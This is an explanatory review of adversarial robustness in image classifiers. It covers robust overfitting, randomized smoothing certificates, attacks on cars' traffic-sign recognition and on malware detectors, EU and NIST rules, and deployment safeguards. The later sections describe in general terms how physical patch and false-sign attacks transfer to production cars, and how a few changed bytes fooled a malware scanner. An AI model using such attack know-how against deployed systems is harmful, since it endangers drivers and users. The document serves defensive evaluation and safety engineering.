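- If τ is larger but still a small enough fraction of ‖μ‖, attention stays nearly uniform and the transformer acts as a linear model. It can still fit the data robustly, but it needs a stronger signal or more examples, and its training time grows in proportion to the number of patches.
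- If τ is at least ‖μ‖, every classifier has a robust test error of at least 25%.

Under the conditions for the two shorter attack ranges, the training loss under attack and the robust test error can both be close to zero, which is evidence against the exact-fit claim. But all the labels in this model are correct, so the theorem has no bearing on whether a transformer can fit wrong labels safely.

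Together, these results support the selection claim because they show that a suitable training method can reach a robust exact fit. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that, on data with both robust and non-robust features, ordinary training reaches a global minimum of its loss by relying on the non-robust features, while adversarial training learns the robust ones.

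### Robust overfitting

These theorems do not predict what Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) call robust overfitting, a problem with adversarial training on real images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, they found that the error on attacked test images reaches a minimum partway through training and then rises, while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling.

| Data set | l-infinity attack limit | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
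|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the minimum came shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. Smoother schedules still led to overfitting, and their best results were worse. Overfitting also occurred with other forms of adversarial training and with l2 attacks, where the CIFAR-10 error rose from 28.4% to 31.1%.

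Stopping early was the best simple remedy. The lowest errors in the table come from checkpoints chosen on the test set, which may make them too low. Rice and colleagues therefore held back 1,000 training images to decide when to stop training a smaller network. It reached 46.9% robust error, almost the same as the 46.7% at its best checkpoint. Without early stopping, the best weight penalty gave an error of 53.0%, and two methods of altering the training images gave about 49%. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier, did clearly better, at 40.2%.

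This is the clearest evidence that overfitting harms the robustness of deep networks trained on standard labels. It gives the exact-fit claim some support, although the harm starts while training loss is still falling and does not depend on an exact fit. But overfitting accounts for only part of the fragility, since stopping training at the best point on CIFAR-10 removes 8.2 of the 51.4 percentage points of error, about a sixth.

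Wider networks can fit their training data more easily, but among the larger networks Rice and colleagues tested, increasing the width reduced robust error both at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. Longer training still raised robust error at every width. A network's capacity to fit the data therefore cannot be the cause of the harm.

### Why robust test accuracy falls

The newest explanation is that unusual training images cause the fall in accuracy on attacked test images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked CIFAR-10's training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, and called the top 10,000 "hard". After the learning rate dropped, adversarial training began to fit the hard images, and accuracy on attacked test images started to fall at the same time. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest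 training images didn't change. The pattern was stronger when training used larger attacks.

A linear classifier shows why attacks affect hard examples most. With the logistic loss, an example's pull on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. For a hard example that scores 1, 1 − p is 0.27, and for an easy one that scores 5, it is 0.007. An attack that lowers both scores by 1 raises these values to 0.50 and 0.018, an increase of 0.23 for the hard example and only 0.011 for the easy one.

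To test whether fitting the hard images causes the harm, Lee and colleagues removed them partway through training. Accuracy on attacked test images improved, and the gain was larger than the gain in ordinary accuracy when they ran the same experiment with ordinary training. The result fits Chen and colleagues' finding that robust overfitting was much milder on CIFAR-10 images selected to match a simple statistical model, since selecting images this way probably removes many unusual ones.

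Wrong labels cannot account for most of the hard images. If about 270 of CIFAR-10's training labels are wrong, the mislabelled images make up less than 3% of the 10,000 hard images, even if all of them are hard. Most of the rest must be correctly labelled but atypical, which favours the exact-fit claim over a narrow version of the noise claim.

However, the attacks themselves may add label noise. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, about a tenth of the attacked images no longer matched their original labels. If that also happens during adversarial training, the network has to fit examples whose labels have become wrong, even though the original data set was clean.

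*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) describes a subtler kind of false label. Suppose an attack makes the network classify a cat image as a dog. The image now contains non-robust dog features, but its training label is still "cat". To fit this example, the network may learn to associate those dog features with cats, which will cause errors on new images.

As a check, the paper relabels such images with the class the attack pushed them towards and trains on them in the ordinary way. Accuracy on unaltered test images settled above 55%, which suggests that the attacks contain useful features of the wrong class. This evidence is weaker than that from Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, because training continued from a network that could already classify images, and some of the accuracy may have come from its earlier training.

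Attack strength matters in all of these accounts. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) reports no robust overfitting when the training attacks are weak, and severe overfitting when they are strong. Wang and colleagues use this pattern to reconcile their theorem, which covers only moderate attacks, with Rice and colleagues' results. However, the 2022 paper disagrees with Lee and colleagues about which images are responsible for the overfitting. The remedy it led to limits the fitting of easy images, which have a small loss under attack.

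Robust overfitting doesn't require label noise, since it also occurs in Donhauser and colleagues' linear models with clean labels. In Hou and colleagues' theory of lazy networks, stopping early is also better when labels are noisy. Neither result describes a deep network that learns its own features. Rice and colleagues' experiments don't show that exact fitting does the same harm in ordinary training, where the network never has to fit attacked images.

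## What does this mean for using large models where mistakes are dangerous or attackers are present?

People can decide whether to use a model without settling why it is fragile, but they need to know where its inputs will come from. In some uses, nobody is trying to make the model fail. For example, a car's vision system may misread a road sign because of fog, dirt or fading. In other uses, such as malware filtering, an attacker searches for inputs that the model gets wrong.

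### Random errors and chosen errors

When nobody is searching for errors, test error is evidence of how often a model will fail, provided the test inputs resemble those it will receive in use. Dangerous uses require very low error rates, which take many tests to establish. If a model makes no errors on 3,000 independent test inputs, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without an error, and the result may no longer apply if the model is used with a new camera or in a different climate.

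An attacker chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random. Suppose only 1% of attempts to fool a model succeed, but each attempt is free. After 300 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is 95%, and the attacker may be able to reuse the successful input.

The theorems on benign overfitting and implicit bias show that some models, such as Hao and Zhang's linear models and Frei and colleagues' two-layer networks, predict well on new inputs but are easy to fool. Low test error therefore doesn't guarantee robustness when attackers are present. The theorems don't prove that any particular large model is fragile, though. To find that out, someone has to attack the model, as Salvatore and colleagues did with their ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

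### How well the remedies work

Cleaning the training labels would probably not make CIFAR-10 networks much more robust, since networks that had memorized about 17 times as many human labelling errors were hardly more fragile. Finer labels helped on some tasks, but an ordinary network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 labels still fails under attack. Early stopping cut robust error from 51% to about 43%, though only in networks already undergoing adversarial training. These measures are easy enough to add to adversarial training, but they don't replace it.

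Bartoldson and colleagues tested how much adversarial training improves with more data and larger models. Their best network trained on 500 million images, most of them synthetic, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about three points above the previous record. Part of the gain came from using computation more efficiently. A network with 79 million parameters and more training data did about a point better than the earlier record holder, which had 267 million parameters, using the same amount of computation. But the researchers estimate that matching human performance would take around 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

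When Bartoldson and colleagues left out the attacked images that no longer matched their original labels, their network's robust accuracy rose to 79.49%. Their upper estimate for human accuracy on the same images was 96.46%.

The table gives the most robust model on each benchmark in the comparison by Bunzel, whose newest entries date from 2024.

| Benchmark and attack limit | Robust accuracy | Same model without attack | Best ordinary model without attack |
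|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The last column somewhat overstates how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often have better architectures. Where Bunzel could compare robust and ordinary models with the same architecture, the average loss was 4 to 14 points, depending on the benchmark.

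This loss matters most where there are no attackers. In the first row of the table, the robust model gets 6.4% of unaltered images wrong and the ordinary one 0.5%. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, the robust model makes fewer errors only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. An error that an attacker has chosen may do far more damage than a random one, which lowers that threshold. But if a system has to cope only with bad weather and not with attackers, adversarial training could make it perform worse.

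Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, and attackers can use other kinds. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reviews studies in which rotations, shifts and changes of colour fooled image classifiers. It also cites evidence that larger language models are more accurate but not consistently more robust, so using a larger model is not a reliable defence.

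Even a classifier that resists small pixel changes can disagree with people about what an image shows. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently choose different labels. Sixty people chose between the same two labels. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time, whereas the four classifiers matched people's answers only 49% to 51% of the time.

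That last figure sounds worse than it is. When two classifiers disagree, exactly one of them can match the person, so their average has to be 50%. The results from 17 other robust classifiers are a better guide, since those classifiers weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. These images are far from ordinary photographs, but an attacker can use unusual images.

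### What randomized smoothing guarantees

Attacks can give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving, for a given input, that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the model's answer.

Randomized smoothing is a certified method that works with any classifier, however large. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the class that the classifier chooses most often. Let p_a be the probability of that class and p_b the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved the guarantee in 2019. As Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, state it, the answer stays the same for every l2 perturbation no longer than

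(σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)),

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier answers "cat" on 90% of the noisy copies and "dog" on the other 10%. The certified radius is then 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The guarantee holds because moving an input by much less than σ hardly changes the distribution of its noisy copies. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even for that classifier, the share of "cat" answers can't fall below Φ(1.28 − r/σ), and the share of "dog" answers can't rise above Φ(−1.28 + r/σ). Both bounds equal one half when r is 0.64. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works or how the attacker found the perturbation, so it also covers attacks not yet invented.

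p_a has to be estimated by sampling. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, the sample shows only that p_a is at least about 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ. Larger radii therefore require more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. To reduce this difficulty, they first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model. They also fine-tune the classifier on cases where the cleaning goes badly wrong.

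The table gives the highest certified accuracy in the comparison at each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least that size.

| Benchmark | Certified l2 radius | Certified accuracy | Same model without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 74.9% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 63.4% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 54.6% | 75.2% |
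| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 46.6% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 74% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 64% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 40% | 68% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 29% | 68% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues call their results the state of the art, but the CIFAR-10 comparison uses only 110-layer ResNets, and larger networks may do better. The ImageNet figures come from just 100 images, so they could easily be off by nine points.

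On CIFAR-10 with l2 attacks of length 0.5, the best model Bunzel lists keeps 87.3% accuracy under known attacks, while the best certified accuracy here is 63.4%. Part of this gap may come from attacks nobody has found, and part from accuracy lost to smoothing. The two numbers alone don't show how much of the gap an attacker could exploit.

The ImageNet radii are also smaller than they look. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over a full-sized image, changes each value by about a third of a colour step. Covering the usual l-infinity limit of four steps would require a radius of at least 6. The certificate doesn't carry over directly to chatbots, because you can't add Gaussian noise to a string of words.

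### Attacks on deployed systems

Most attack research targets a model on its own, but a model in a product is one part of a larger system. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how much difference this makes. They reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a stop sign or a speed-limit sign from a car's camera, and tried them on four 2023 or 2024 car models from brands that sell well in the United States. They had no access to the cars' software, so they built each attack against a public model and hoped it would transfer to the cars.

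In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, the attack never worked. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. But in the other two combinations, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, the attack worked on every run.

The published success rates were a poor guide to which attacks would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one of the two attacks that succeeded had a published rate of only 18.9%. A manufacturer who relied on the laboratory figures would have overestimated the average danger and missed the serious weakness in one car.

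Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for many of the failures. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it. In one test, the sign was visible for one second and then hidden for a minute, and these cars still had it in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the camera might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign throughout on only about 35% of approaches.

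The same memory makes false signs more dangerous, because an attacker has to fool the camera only once. If a false sign has a 10% chance of fooling the camera at each of ten moments, it will succeed at least once about 65% of the time. A design feature that happens to protect against one attack can therefore make another easier.

The 28 failures are weak evidence that the cars would resist a determined opponent, though the study is good evidence that laboratory success rates don't transfer to products. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph in good light and ran each combination three times. Three failures in three runs rule out only success rates above about 63%, at the usual 95% confidence. The attacks were also published ones that nobody had adapted to these cars.

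Attacks are easier when the attacker controls the input completely. A file reaches a malware scanner exactly as the attacker wrote it, whereas a sticker on a sign has to work from different distances and angles. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that changing just a few bytes of a file was enough to exploit a weakness in a deployed system. It argues that researchers should look for attacks that cause specific harm in real systems instead of attacking isolated models.

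### What the law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it treats mistakes and attacks separately. One paragraph covers errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans. Another covers attempts to exploit a system's weaknesses, and calls, where appropriate, for measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must also state accuracy levels in the instructions for use.

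Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets no minimum robust accuracy and no attack radius. What counts as "appropriate" will depend largely on technical standards, which are late. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from Danish Standards, says the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly so that companies could have the standards and guidelines first. It gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to separate EU rules on vehicle approval.

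In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences. It defines terms for evasion (NIST's name for attacks that use adversarial examples), data poisoning, privacy breaches and other attacks. The taxonomy is guidance, not law, and is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common language. A company can use it to list the threats it has considered, but using its terms is not evidence that a system resists any of them.

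### What a deployer can justify

Where attackers are likely, neither high test accuracy nor a good score against standard attacks justifies calling a model safe. Several published defences resisted standard attacks but failed when researchers designed attacks for them. On RobustBench, the public leaderboard from which Bunzel took the robust models, such adaptive attacks complement the standard suite, AutoAttack.

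A deployer should therefore have skilled testers who know the system's defences attack the complete system, and should repeat the tests when the model or the defences change. If the testers fail, the deployer can report how much access and time they had and which kinds of input changes they tried. Evidence can support this claim, which is much narrower than calling the system "robust". A certificate supports a stronger claim about a smaller set of input changes.

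Since tests can miss attacks, the deployer should also limit what a successful attack can do. For example, a model that reads invoices can prepare a payment for a person to approve without being able to send the money. Limiting how often an outsider can query the model slows the search for an input that fools it, but doesn't help against someone who can practise on a similar model elsewhere.

Safeguards outside the model are most useful when they don't depend on the model's inputs. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated attacks on OpenPilot, driving software that uses a camera to steer and control speed. They added errors to the network's outputs instead of using real patches, and took the sizes of those errors from earlier attack studies. They then compared emergency braking that relied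 on the compromised outputs with braking that had its own sensor.

Under Chen and colleagues' braking rule, a car travelling at 50 mph behind one doing 30 brakes when the gap is about 53 metres. If an attack makes the car ahead seem 15 metres farther away, brakes that rely on the attacked network come on at 38 metres, while brakes with their own sensor are unaffected. Chen and colleagues concluded that independent sensors are critical for emergency braking, and that basic safeguards and human drivers may prevent more accidents than some automated defences based on machine learning.

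However, human supervision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Chen and colleagues assumed that a driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, during which a car at 50 mph travels 56 metres. In their simulations, attacks on steering remained hard to counter, though very alert drivers did notably better. Safeguards can also interfere with each other. The simulated driver's emergency response was to brake without changing the steering, which is little help when the car is leaving its lane. A deployer has to decide in advance which safeguard takes priority and test them together.
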